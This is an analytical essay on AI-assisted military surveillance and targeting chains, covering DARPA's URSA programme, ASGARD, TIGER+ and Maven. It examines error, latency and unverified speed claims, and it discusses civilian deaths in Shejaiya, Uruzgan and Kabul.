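DARPA brought in legal and ethical advisers before it had companies under contract. Root told FCW that a panel of lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and academics met every quarter and gave written technical guidance. Paul Scharre, one of the advisers, had been surprised that a surveillance programme received this attention. But he said in Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019) that it mattered quite a bit what information a system conveyed to people and how. Root's rule was to use autonomy while suspicion was low and to give humans more control as suspicion rose.

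GCN described a 36-month effort in two phases. FCW listed four companies in the first phase: Draper Laboratory, Scientific Systems, SRI International and Soar Technology (SoarTech). Root expected DARPA to keep about two of them. Kitware, a computer-vision company on SoarTech's team, said that the first phase had three teams and that only SoarTech's continued. Kitware's job was to detect people in video, recognise them when they reappeared and classify their movements. It planned field tests from 2020 to the spring of 2022.

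*Automated Decision Support for Collaborative, Interactive Classification* (Jones, Bixler and colleagues, 2023) reports results for one component of the team's system, called ISOLATE. A human mission commander had between one and three hours to classify the people in an area as threats or non-threats, which was too short to learn how residents normally behaved. Air and ground robots could greet people, hand out water, play music, read the news, ask for identification or order everyone to leave. Software turned people's resulting movements into simple descriptions such as "move away" or "run", then used statistics to estimate how strongly the evidence pointed to a threat and how uncertain that estimate was.

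The Logical Reasoner, the component that Jones and colleagues tested, suggested whom to probe next and how. For example, it might suggest giving someone who had avoided the robots a chance to obey an instruction, or trying to draw a suspect out of a crowd. The commander could choose every probe himself or let the system launch some within limits he set. The team tried a fully autonomous mode only as a proof of concept. In every mode intended for use, the commander made the final classification, with a bias against marking a harmless person as a threat.

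The team tested the system in simulation and with role-players in urban settings. In the last event, the probes commanders picked ranked on average above 65 per cent of the software's suggestions, compared with about 50 per cent for random picks. Agreement between commanders and the software fell as missions went on and unfamiliar situations arose. The robots covered 65 per cent of the area with probes launched autonomously, against an estimated ideal of 75 to 85 per cent. The researchers did not aim for more, partly because further probing would annoy the population. On a scale from 1 to 7, commanders rated the usefulness of delegating probes at 3.66 and their frustration at 2.54. The usefulness score is below the scale's midpoint of 4, although Jones and colleagues call it slightly above average.

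In the most encouraging result, commanders in a subset of runs classified people more accurately when they delegated more to the system. The robots also collected more evidence in those cases, which plausibly explains the higher accuracy. But if commanders delegated more when a run was going smoothly, some of the difference would come from those runs being easier.

The measure of accuracy is also a poor guide to the danger for civilians, because it does not separate missed threats from harmless people marked as threats. It is the percentage of people the commander classified correctly minus the percentage he got wrong. On the invented block, a commander who marked all 200 adults as non-threats would score 96 out of 100 without finding a single fighter. Jones and colleagues give no separate false-alarm rate, so readers cannot work out how many of the people commanders marked as threats really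 were threats. DARPA's 2020 call had described the right comparison, which would compare the whole system with an unaided human who only watched, by how many threats and how many non-threats each identified correctly.

### Can behaviour reveal hostile intent?

The Logical Reasoner relied partly on advice from experienced specialists and on assumptions about how threatening and harmless people would react to a robot. Root admitted to FCW that there was little data on such encounters because nobody had tried them. Role-players could supply some data, and Ravenswood Solutions, a contractor on the tests, provided 150 of them to act as hostile and non-hostile people. It also recorded their movements and supplied writers for the scenarios. The researchers therefore knew who was meant to be hostile, which they would not know in a real city. But if the writers and engineers had the same idea of how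 a hostile person behaves, the software could do well in the tests by recognising that behaviour, even if real hostile people behave differently.

Civilians may also be hostile to a robot. Root said that people would probably react angrily to a drone buzzing in their faces, that someone having a bad day might throw a rock at it, and that innocent suspects under interrogation are often the angry ones. He accepted that the machines might terrorise the population and make things worse. A fighter who knows how the test works can accept the water, show a borrowed identity card and walk calmly home. Once fighters do this, a polite response is little evidence that someone is a civilian, and most of the people who fail the test are frightened or confused civilians.

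Root replied that soldiers already have to make this judgement, often in seconds, and that more information beforehand would help them. The system would sometimes be wrong, he said, but "better than the nothing we have now". If a person didn't respond to sound, the machines could try light, which would at least allow for deafness. He said he was not convinced that it would work. His argument is strongest where the alternative is a soldier meeting a stranger at a corner. It is weaker if the soldier could have waited behind cover, or if a record of failed tests makes him more willing to fire than he would have been with no information.

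Root preferred to see URSA as a way of getting civilians out of danger, which does not require judging anyone's intent. A warning that sends a family indoors does some good even if it gives the software no useful information. With fewer civilians around, a detector's flags are also more likely to be right. But Root then said that anyone left outside would have hostile intent, and acknowledged a moment later that someone might have a very good reason to stay.

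The people who stay may be the ones most likely to fail the tests, because they are old, deaf, ill or looking for a child. If 16 civilians remain with the four fighters and the detector flags a quarter of them, it will flag, on average, four civilians and 3.6 fighters. Only about 47 per cent of the flags will then be correct, instead of 82. A commander who assumes that all the civilians have left will be most confident in the flags in the very cases where he should be asking who could not leave.

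Scharre told Defense One that he was comfortable with machines presenting facts but less so with machines making judgements, such as whether a person is a combatant. ISOLATE's software did both, since it described what someone did, such as "move away", and also estimated threat, which is a judgement. For the man on the roof, a factual report would be "adult, holding an object about a metre long, has not responded to two spoken warnings". The platoon leader can compare that with the picture and ask whether the man could hear the warnings. If he receives only "armed hostile", he has to trust that someone else has already asked whether the man could hear them.

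## How a detection reaches the person who decides to fire

Suppose the drone operator on the invented block takes the long object for a rifle, and the company commander requests mortar fire on the roof. An officer at battalion headquarters, several kilometres away, has to approve or refuse the request and may not have seen any of the video. By the time the officer decides, the sighting has become a label, a symbol on a map, part of a merged report and a target with a suggested weapon.

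Armies are handing more of these steps to software. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes the British version, the digital targeting web, as a set of linked systems in which sensors detect threats, "deciders" analyse them and choose a response, and "effectors", which include weapons, carry it out. The government plans a basic version in 2026 and the full web in 2027.

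### From the picture to the map

The operator or recognition software reduces the video to a label such as "armed adult". People who have no time to watch the video can use the label, but it leaves out details such as a washing line beside the person or what the person was doing a minute earlier.

The operator's display usually leaves out how uncertain the software is. Recognition software gives each label a score, and a display may draw a box around everything above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, scores of 0.61 and 0.99 produce the same red box. Even a visible score can mislead, because an operator may assume that nine in ten labels scored 0.9 are correct, which is justified only if someone has checked this in similar conditions. The operator can still correct a mistake fairly easily at this stage by zooming in, waiting or asking a colleague to look.

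The label then becomes a symbol on the common operating picture, the shared map that shows a force its own positions, reports and suspected enemies. The map shows where the man is in relation to the platoon, which can stop the force from firing on its own soldiers. But it makes the sighting look more exact than it is. The symbol sits on one point even if the drone's position is wrong by tens of metres. A flat map doesn't show which floor someone is on, so a man on the roof and a family on the third floor appear at the same spot. Unless the symbol shows the sighting's age, a sighting from this morning looks the same as one from two minutes ago.

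The report is now harder to correct. If the operator realises that the rifle was a pipe and says so over the radio, the symbol stays on the map until someone with editing permission removes it. A report can also be made but never change the soldiers' understanding of the situation, as happened at Shejaiya in Gaza before Israeli soldiers killed three hostages in December 2023.

Maintaining such a map takes people. ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government contracting, describes a Florida National Guard exercise in autumn 2026 in which troops reported positions and threats from their devices. A headquarters team linked about 82 devices and combined the reports with eight video feeds, and staff in Colorado and the Washington area could watch the result. First Lieutenant Lisa Casares, who worked on the system, said having specialists for each part kept the shared view intact and let the team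 fix problems quickly. An infantry company fighting in a street is unlikely to have those specialists. ExecutiveGov does not report how many of the map's symbols were correct.

### Merging several reports

Data fusion means combining reports from several sources into one estimate. The software first has to work out which reports concern the same person. Suppose the 200 adults are spread evenly over a block 100 m square. The alley sensor detects footsteps, and 15 seconds later the drone's camera finds a man nearby. At a walking pace, whoever made the footsteps could now be anywhere within 21 m, and a circle of that radius inside the block contains about 28 adults on average. Walls would rule some out. If the software joins the two reports, the officer may read that the man "moved from the alley to the roof", although no sensor recorded that movement.

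The software then combines the evidence and may count the same evidence twice. With the detector described earlier, a flagged adult on this block has about a 27 per cent chance of being a fighter. Suppose the drone's software sends its flag to the network, and the platoon leader, who heard about the man over the radio, enters him again on a tablet. If the fusion software treats the second entry as an independent flag, it calculates an 87 per cent chance that he is a fighter. A third entry raises the figure above 99 per cent. All three entries come from a single observation, so the correct figure is still about 27 per cent.

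Every entry needs to identify the original observation it came from, so that the software counts that observation only once. This link would also let the operator withdraw a mistake from the merged estimate as well as from his own report. The software also needs evidence against the identification. If the form on the tablet has a box for "armed person" but nowhere to record "hanging up washing", the estimate can only go up.

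*Building the Digital Targeting Web*, from the UK's defence research laboratory, Dstl, describes SAPIENT, a standard that lets different sensors with their own AI work in one network and helps merge their data. A shared format makes it easier to keep the time, source and confidence attached to a detection, but the officer at battalion sees these details only if his screen is designed to show them.

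More sources do not always lead to a better judgement. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship because an AI system with access to intercepted signals and public information had led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The article is mainly about deliberate deception, and it warns that giving a system more data makes it more useful but also more exposed to an enemy who corrupts that data.

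### The recommendation

The British Army's part of the digital targeting web is a network called ASGARD. Rozouvan's *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed* gives its sequence as sense, identify, weapon, decide, effect. Before the decision, AI helps to identify and rank targets and then suggests weapons. An officer who starts with a ranked target and a suggested weapon may well consider whether the weapon is right before he considers whether the man is a fighter.

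The recommendation can also include an assessment of the attack. il Giornale's *L’arma segreta che rivoluziona la guerra in Europa* describes an ASGARD component called PRIISM that produces legal assessments, estimates harm to civilians and matches weapons to targets. An officer in a hurry might otherwise do these tasks badly or skip them. But any estimate of civilian harm depends on how many people the map shows in the building. If someone has entered "nobody seen" for the third floor and the software treats this as zero people, the estimate will leave out anyone living there. A list of weapons may also omit alternatives such as looking again, sending a warning or doing nothing.

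POST gives a hypothetical example of the whole process. A radar detects a "suspected enemy tank", and the system tells a commander that a drone is close enough to confirm it. The drone confirms "the position of the enemy tank", and the system matches the tank to the best weapon nearby. POST drops the word "suspected" at the second step, although the drone has only confirmed where the tank is. The drone's picture would probably be enough to identify a tank, but confirming the position of a man on a roof would not establish whether he is a legitimate target.

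The officer at battalion can still refuse, ask for the live video or call the drone operator. He has the most power to stop the attack, but unless he watches the video or talks to the operator, he knows less about the man than the operator did.

### Sixty-seven seconds

Each step also takes time. Suppose the video reaches the operator after 2 seconds, labelling takes 15, relaying the report to battalion takes 20 and approval takes 30. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second can cover these distances in the meantime:

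| Step | Time | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|
| Video reaches the operator | 2 s | 2.8 m |
| Labelling | 15 s | 21 m |
| Relay to battalion | 20 s | 28 m |
| Approval | 30 s | 42 m |
| Total | 67 s | about 94 m |

A distance of 94 m is nearly the length of the block, so the man could have left the building and a resident could have taken his place on the roof. He may also have stayed still or walked in a circle. The time a mortar round takes to land adds to the delay.

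A faster chain reduces this error. If software cut labelling and relay to a second each, the total would fall to 34 seconds and the distance to about 48 m, and the officer would still have his 30 seconds. Better labelling and relay could make the chain only about twice as fast, because video takes 2 seconds and approval takes 30. A chain ten times as fast would take 6.7 seconds. After 2 seconds for video, that would leave less than 5 for labelling, relay and the officer's decision, which is hardly enough time to look at a picture, let alone ask the operator about the washing line.

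If a report used to take an hour to arrive and spent fifty minutes of that in somebody's inbox, software could deliver it in ten minutes without anyone checking it less. When software is said to make the process faster, a breakdown of the time spent on each step is therefore needed to tell whether it cut waiting or checking.

The officer can also reduce the error without deciding faster. If the drone keeps its camera on the man and the officer watches the live video as he approves, his information is about 2 seconds old, however long the earlier steps took. Extra time then helps the officer, because the man may put the object down or start attaching it to an aerial. If the man goes indoors, the officer should treat the sighting as out of date. But waiting prolongs the danger to soldiers when they are under fire from the roof, and someone has to keep a drone there.

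### ASGARD in Kenya

In 2026 the British Army connected ground robots to ASGARD for the first time, during Exercise Haraka Storm in Kenya. LB.ua's *ARX Robotics першою інтегрувала НРК у мережу виявлення цілей Asgard Британської армії* (2026) relays a press release from the robots' German manufacturer, ARX Robotics. Two of its Gereon robots, working with the army's 4th Brigade, detected targets and sent the information straight to ASGARD. Infantry also used a Gereon as a remote observation post on a supply route. According to ARX, the time from detection through decision to response fell by a factor of ten.

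CHIP's *Robot znalazł cel, a AI przekazała go dalej. Wojskowi przyspieszyli atak 10-krotnie* (2026) points out that the company did not publish the times before and after, a detailed method of measurement or an account of what the AI did. Readers therefore cannot tell when timing began, what the earlier process was or how long anyone spent checking a target. The figure has nevertheless spread to the headline of New Atlas' *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* and to UA.News' *ARX Robotics integrates ground robot into British Army network*, which repeats it from a defence magazine. These reports all appear to go back to ARX, so they are no better as evidence than a single report, like the repeated entries for the man on the roof.

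In *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'*, a 2025 UK Ministry of Defence press release, the head of the Army, General Sir Roly Walker, said of ASGARD, "What took hours, now takes minutes." He was speaking after trials in Estonia, more than a year before the robots joined the network, so his comparison does not cover them. The release also gives the Army's ten-year target of a tenfold increase in "lethality". Kiến Thức's *Quân đội Anh lên kế hoạch tác chiến* reports a later claim by Walker that ASGARD had cut a planning cycle from 72 hours to 60 minutes. That cycle was for a corps, a formation of tens of thousands of soldiers, so the figure does not show how long a single attack takes.

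Neither the ministry nor an independent evaluator appears to have published a measurement that supports the tenfold figure, though the Army may have one. UA.News reports that the brigade's commander, Brigadier Tom Robinson, said exercises like this helped assess how new technology affects soldiers' effectiveness.

More is public about the target in a trial at the previous year's Haraka Storm. According to Calibre Defence's *Haraka Storm*, a Gereon found an imitation armoured vehicle and sent its coordinates to the exercise headquarters, which attacked it with an HX-2, a munition that can circle before it strikes. *UGVs put to the test*, in the Army's magazine Soldier, presented this as a demonstration of shorter decision cycles. The trial was a fair test of whether the data got through, but the target was much easier to identify than a man on a roof, who may be a resident, because residents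 do not own armoured vehicles.

### TIGER+ in South Korea

On 14 October 2026, the South Korean army held an exercise at a training ground in Yangpyeong under its modernisation programme, Army TIGER+. The Korea Times' *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill* reports that the army flew 19 reconnaissance drones of nine types, which sent live video to a command post. After a drone located a simulated enemy position, an AI decision-support system recommended a weapon. Officers reviewed the recommendation, the battalion commander made the final decision, and a 120 mm mortar fired. Three drones carrying grenades then attacked a simulated troop concentration.

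This chain has a clear place for human judgement, since several officers reviewed the choice of weapon before the commander decided. However, the organisers had already decided that the position was an enemy one, and the published accounts do not mention anyone questioning a target. The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* describes the event as a display of the army's vision for 2040, with 85 advanced systems. Refusing to fire would have spoiled the display, so the commander's approval is little evidence of how he would treat a doubtful sighting.

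The Korea Herald's *Here's how Army plans to deploy AI, drones to breach enemy minefields*, which covers an earlier drill at the same site, describes an armoured engineering vehicle whose software automatically distinguishes friendly people and equipment from hostile ones. The vehicle is meant for urban as well as mountainous areas, but residents are neither friendly nor hostile in this sense. The article gives no error rate. According to The Straits Times, the army also wants to train AI systems on data from its training grounds. If that data shows only soldiers playing the two sides, the systems will have few examples of civilians to learn from.

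### African Lion and Maven

ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) describes the Maven Smart System as a single interface that combines sensor and intelligence feeds and lets users identify targets, weigh responses and follow the results. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017, and the software company Palantir leads work on the current system. American forces used it at African Lion 2026, a multinational exercise in Morocco.

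CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) reports that staff at an operations centre in Agadir coordinated the exercise's forces from hundreds of miles away from the mock battlefield. They made one decision in three minutes. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero said, "Five years ago, this might have taken two or three hours." A human approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike.

If the estimate is right, the process was 40 to 60 times faster. A person can walk about 10 km in two hours and about 250 m in three minutes, so the slower process would have been of little use against anyone on the move. However, Leonguerrero was comparing one decision with his own estimate of what it might have taken five years earlier. Nobody reports running the same scenario with both processes, and CBS News does not report how much of the three minutes the approving officer spent examining the target.

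Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, has made the larger claim that planning 1,000 strikes in one day, which used to take 50 people two weeks, now takes one person four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). That averages 14.4 seconds per strike. Sankar insisted that AI was not picking the targets, and other people may check them before or after the planning. Checking each target for even two minutes would take more than 33 hours of work, so the four hours cannot include such checks.

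More than 100,000 personnel use Maven, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marines opened it to all their commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

### The language model inside Maven

At the time of African Lion, Maven's users could ask it questions in plain English. Military and industry sources told CBS News that this feature relied on Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. In February 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

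On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC's report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, cites several people familiar with the matter who said Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's designation in September, while another court had sided with Anthropic over wider government restrictions. Sankar, who works for the contractor, said that models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia had replaced Claude, and that users building applications choose which to use. He also said the change had no operational impact, but no public test supports this.

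The switch from Claude to other models can make it harder for analysts to notice when a summary leaves out uncertainty. According to Scientific American, Claude summarised information and could not fire anything, but each AI model fails in its own ways. An analyst who had learned where Claude's summaries often went wrong now has to learn this again for other models. A source told the BBC that officials often used the technology for one-page briefs, which they passed up the chain of command. If a model changes "possibly armed" to "armed" in such a brief, the officer who reads it has no reason to suspect that anyone was unsure.

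Maven's record outside exercises is also disputed. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* cites a Bloomberg report that Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI before a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed at least 123 children. Sankar called this account inaccurate and thought human error likely, but deferred to the military's final report. Palantir said it had since added AI agents to check a step in the process that Palantir does not run.

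### Counting wrong identifications

The public accounts of the three exercises contain many claims about speed and a few about reach and manpower. ARX told LB.ua that its robot could work up to 20 km ahead of the troops in an earlier trial in Estonia. A lieutenant at African Lion estimated that two robots had replaced about 40 people in one drill. None of the accounts gives the number of wrong identifications or the number of targets that an officer refused. All three exercises took place away from populated cities, in Kenyan countryside, on a Korean training ground and in the Moroccan desert.

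Combat figures can have the same gap. POST cites a Ukrainian government statement that the country's DELTA system supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, but this figure leaves out mistaken strikes. In Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026), critics warn that faster targeting decisions will inevitably lead to more civilian casualties. "Inevitably" is too strong, because fresher information could prevent some mistakes, but more attacks can also mean more mistakes. If a force attacks 20 targets a day and one is a misidentified civilian, the same error rate at 200 attacks a day would mean ten misidentified civilians. To keep the number at one, the error rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

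An exercise could measure this. A force could run the same scenarios on its old and new networks, using role-players like those in DARPA's URSA tests. Evaluators could record whether each approved target was a fighter and how old the officer's information was. For each mistake, they could record the step where it began and who, if anyone, caught it. They would also need to count the fighters each network missed.

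## Three cases in which surveillance contributed to or failed to prevent wrongful deaths

The exercises in Kenya, South Korea and Morocco produced no public count of wrong identifications. Armies sometimes investigate when they kill the wrong people in a war, and publish part of what they find. Three such inquiries concern the deaths of three Israeli hostages in Gaza City in 2023, up to 23 Afghan travellers on a mountain road in 2010, and ten people in Kabul in 2021. In each case, a camera recorded evidence before the last shot that hostages or civilians were present, but this did not stop the attack.

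### Shejaiya, December 2023

Yotam Haim, Alon Shamriz and Samer Talalka were among the hostages Hamas took on 7 October 2023. Two months later they were in Shejaiya, a neighbourhood of Gaza City where Israeli troops were fighting at close quarters. The main official account of their deaths is *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (2023), which the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published thirteen days after they were shot.

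On 10 December, soldiers found a note with the Hebrew word for "help" beside a Hamas member's identity card at a tunnel exit, and took the note for bait. Fabian (2023), in *Battalion chief told hostage to approach*, reports that the IDF's spokesman, Rear Admiral Daniel Hagari, later said Hamas had held the three men in that tunnel. The IDF estimates that the men's guards moved them to a building above ground when Israeli troops arrived.

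The same day, about 600 m from the tunnel, soldiers of the Golani Brigade sent a dog with a camera into a building to look for explosives. Gunmen killed the dog, and in the battle that followed the soldiers heard cries of "help" and "hostages" in Hebrew. They suspected a trick because Hamas had tried to draw soldiers into rigged buildings before, and Israeli engineers thought this building was rigged too. The soldiers withdrew and directed helicopter and tank fire at it. The hostages survived and probably fled once their guards were dead. The dog's camera had recorded their voices but not their faces, and the IDF did not recover it until 18 December.

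On 14 December, the IDF identified signs reading "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" in drone footage of another building. Blue barrels stood beneath the window, and soldiers had found explosives in similar barrels elsewhere in Shejaiya. Hagari said in a briefing that the forces had therefore marked the building as booby-trapped (IDF, 2023).

The next morning, a marksman in a house saw three shirtless men in the street, one with a white flag. They were about 200 m from the signs and, according to Ynetnews, 40 yards from the marksman. He fired, killing Shamriz and Talalka, and Haim fled into a building. About fifteen minutes later, Haim shouted in Hebrew for help. The battalion commander ordered his men to hold fire and called to Haim to come towards them. When Haim came out, two soldiers killed him. The IDF concluded that the two soldiers had not heard the order because of noise from a tank.

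### Where the warnings failed

Nobody recovered the recording from the dog's camera in time. Ynetnews reports that retrieving it had low priority after an ambush killed nine soldiers, and that troops at first avoided the building for fear of explosives. If they had recovered it sooner, specialists could have replayed it and asked the hostages' families whether they recognised the voices. But soldiers had already heard the same cries and dismissed them, so a live link to the camera might have added little to what they could hear through the wall.

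The soldiers had some reason to misread the cries, the note and the signs as bait. But if an officer gave each clue only a 20 per cent chance of being genuine, and the chances were independent, there would be a 49 per cent chance that at least one was genuine. The true figure might be lower, because a single Hamas deception plan could have produced all three. Even so, an officer who knew of all three had more reason to investigate than one who knew only of the signs.

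The signs might have been bait or genuine, and the army could have prepared for both possibilities by keeping soldiers out of the building and warning every unit nearby that unarmed men speaking Hebrew might approach. But soldiers who saw "booby-trapped" marked on a map would have known only to stay out.

Commanders often did not pass on the information that did reach them. Ynetnews reports that division staff reviewed photographs of the signs and dismissed them. Israel National News relays a report by the broadcaster Kan that nobody told the 17th Battalion about the signs when it relieved another battalion on the morning of the shooting. Commanders also knew that hostages were probably in Shejaiya and had prevented strikes on some suspected locations, but they did not tell the front-line soldiers this or instruct them on what to do if they met a hostage.

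According to The Times of Israel's *IDF didn't consider hostages could be walking around warzone*, the army had not planned for hostages moving about on their own. It had special forces ready to intervene if a unit found a building with hostages inside, but this did not help men who had already escaped. After the shooting, new instructions told soldiers to look out for Hebrew speech, raised hands and clothing.

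Haim's mother, Iris, puts more of the blame on headquarters. Israel National News' *Hostage's mother accuses IDF commander of failing to save her son* (2026) describes her letter to Major General Nitzan Alon, who headed the IDF's directorate for hostages. In it, she accuses him of dismissing soldiers' reports of Hebrew voices and a notebook in the hostages' handwriting. The IDF's published findings do not mention the notebook, but the chief of staff, Lieutenant General Herzi Halevi, concluded that communication between Alon's command and the troops had to improve in both directions.

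### What the soldiers saw and what they had orders to do

The marksman had a sight with fourfold magnification and the morning was sunny, so distance and darkness do not explain his mistake. But he was looking through a narrow gap between buildings, and a tree partly blocked his view. Soldiers told Kan he had not seen the white flag. Ynetnews reports that he had seen it but said nobody was waving it, and Hagari said the marksman had reported the flag truthfully after firing. An IDF official quoted by DW said the soldier believed the men were trying to lure troops into a trap.

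The IDF later found images, including aerial footage, that showed the three men and the flag. According to Ynetnews, the men had stood with the flag for 20 to 30 seconds at the place where the marksman fired on them. The published findings do not establish whether anyone was watching the aerial footage live. Anyone who was would have needed a way to contact the marksman at his window within half a minute.

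Press accounts of the orders also differ from the IDF's. Ynetnews reports that soldiers regarded the area as "red", meaning closed to Gazan civilians, and suspected anyone they saw there. According to Kan, the marksman's briefing allowed him to shoot at any suspicious person north of the building. In a Channel 13 documentary, a soldier told Iris Haim that the orders were to shoot all men on sight and to use judgement with women and children, The Jerusalem Post reports. Another soldier said the army had labelled the neighbourhood a "destruction zone", according to Truthout's *Israeli Military Ordered Soldiers in Gaza to “Shoot to Kill” Every Man*.

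Halevi found that the shooting did not match the risk and that the marksman should have confirmed whom he was shooting at. Israel National News reports that the IDF's investigation found a violation of the rules of engagement. If so, the army needed to make sure soldiers knew and followed an adequate rule. But if the soldiers in the documentary described their orders correctly, the marksman was following the rule he had received, and a clearer picture would only have confirmed that the three figures were men.

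Accounts of Haim's death conflict too. VINnews' *Investigation Reveals Tragic Mistakes Leading To Hostage Yotam Haim’s Death* (2025) relays testimony from Israeli army radio that an officer told the battalion commander, "I think it's one of ours." The commander ordered his troops to stop firing completely and stay silent, but the tank's engine kept running. He noticed the engine but called Haim out anyway. One soldier told Haim's mother, Iris, that he had only seconds to pass on the order to men farther away. The brigade commander told her that everyone had heard it, but the soldier who shot her son denied this.

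In all these accounts, the commander had about fifteen minutes between the first shots and the last, and by the end he had strong evidence that Haim was not a fighter. But he called Haim out before making sure every soldier with a view of the door knew about the order. Halevi concluded that the army could have prevented the deaths, but that there had been no malice. He decided not to take action against those involved, at least until the end of the war.

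### Uruzgan, February 2010

The second case happened on dirt roads in the mountains of southern Afghanistan, so it provides little evidence about searching buildings. The drone was armed, but helicopters carried out the attack. The case is still useful because the public record includes much of what the people watching the video said to one another.

On 21 February 2010, US special forces and Afghan troops were in the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province, when three vehicles approached carrying more than 30 people, including students, shopkeepers and families on their way to medical appointments. A Predator drone followed the vehicles, and its crew in Nevada reported by radio to a controller with the troops at Khod, who directed aircraft for the ground commander. Analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and typed their observations to the crew. The ground commander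 came to believe that the vehicles were bringing Taliban fighters to attack his force. Later that morning, two helicopters attacked the vehicles.

U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured. According to CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, the investigation found that none of the victims was an insurgent.

Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011), in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*, published the official transcript of the Predator crew's conversations and radio calls. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory, sets the transcript beside the investigation's other records. In a few minutes before dawn, the information changed like this:

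| Time | What the people watching observed or wrote | What the crew said or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 5.34 | The crew thought they saw a rifle, and the screeners wrote "possible weapon" | The pilot told the controller that one man had a "possible rifle" |
| 5.36–5.38 | The screeners reported one child, then two | The crew objected, and the pilot told the controller "two possible children" |
| 5.40–5.41 | The screeners wrote that a man had helped a child into a vehicle, and the crew thought they saw a scuffle | The pilot reported the "potential use of human shields" without asking the screeners |

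The pilot complained to his crew, "Why didn't he say possible child?" and then added the word himself. He later told investigators that he used "possible" when the crew was unsure of a screener's report. This is sensible if a crew does it evenly, but this crew questioned reports of children much more than reports of weapons.

The crew also treated a lack of evidence as suspicious. When they could see no weapons, the pilot suggested that the men were hiding them under their clothes. If the crew would have suspected the men whether or not weapons were visible, not seeing any could never count in the men's favour. When the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, the sensor operator took this as a sign that they were Taliban, although dawn prayer is an ordinary practice for devout Muslims.

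The reports became more alarming as they passed between units. At 5.31, the controller stressed that the force still needed positive identification before it could attack. At 5.36, a special forces headquarters in Kandahar logged positive identification of 43 to 55 people carrying weapons. The ground commander asked for aircraft as a precaution, but the helicopter crews received the request as an emergency, with troops already in contact with the enemy. Once airborne, one of their commanders described 35 to 50 Taliban manoeuvring on the force's positions.

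The Kandahar headquarters had the drone's video on a giant screen. The captain on duty had been in the post for three weeks and acknowledged reports without questioning them. He later told the investigation that he "just monitored and saw what happened". He did not wake the senior officers, and neither he nor his counterpart at the other headquarters called the military lawyers available to them.

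### Who was to blame at Uruzgan

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US Army's investigation, found that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. He also found that command posts had failed to give the ground commander evidence and analysis that the vehicles were not hostile. Stars and Stripes also describes failures at two command posts and poor reporting by the crew. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) that General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, disciplined six officers. He asked the Air Force to investigate the crew separately because McHale could not recommend discipline for them.

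One of McHale's investigators counted 19 passages in the transcript that suggested the Predator crew was predisposed to confirm a target, and 13 in which the crew modified the screeners' assessments. The squadron commander disputed the verdict on his crew, saying that they had vented their frustration only on the intercom and that the pilot never let it affect his radio reports. He also argued that the controller at Khod had been eager for a strike before the crew arrived.

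The change from "two children" to "two possible children" counts against his claim about the radio. His point about the controller has more support. In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, Gregory concludes that others had already portrayed the convoy as a threat and that the crew enthusiastically reinforced this. He criticises writers who rely on the transcript alone and therefore put most of the blame on the people it records.

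The wider file also lacks testimony from the sensor operators, and the military has not released the drone's video or a full record of the typed messages. Outsiders can compare the crew's reports with the screeners', but they cannot check either against the video.

### Kabul, August 2021

The third case was a drone strike in Kabul. On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. Three days later, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the courtyard of a house. The strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

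American forces had intelligence that the Afghan branch of Islamic State would use a white Corolla in another attack. Drones followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours. The people watching saw him stop at a building they associated with the group, handle a bag like one they linked to the airport attack, and load containers they thought held explosives. The building was connected to his employer, and The New York Times later published evidence that the containers held water.

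Each observation seemed to support the one before it, but in a busy city such a series can occur by chance. Suppose there are 10,000 white Corollas in Kabul and one carries a bomb. If one innocent driver in 100 visits a suspect building, one in ten of those carries a similar bag, and one in ten of those loads heavy containers, about one innocent car will fit the whole pattern. Even if the bomber's car always fits it, a car that fits has only an even chance of being the bomber's. These numbers are invented, but over eight hours of surveillance Ahmadi had many opportunities to do something that looked suspicious.

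The US military at first defended the strike, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "righteous". The military admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the newspaper published its investigation. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and presented his findings in November. He called it an "honest mistake" and found no violation of the law, including the law of war. He attributed it to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new information as support for an existing belief. It differs from automation bias because the belief need not come from a machine.

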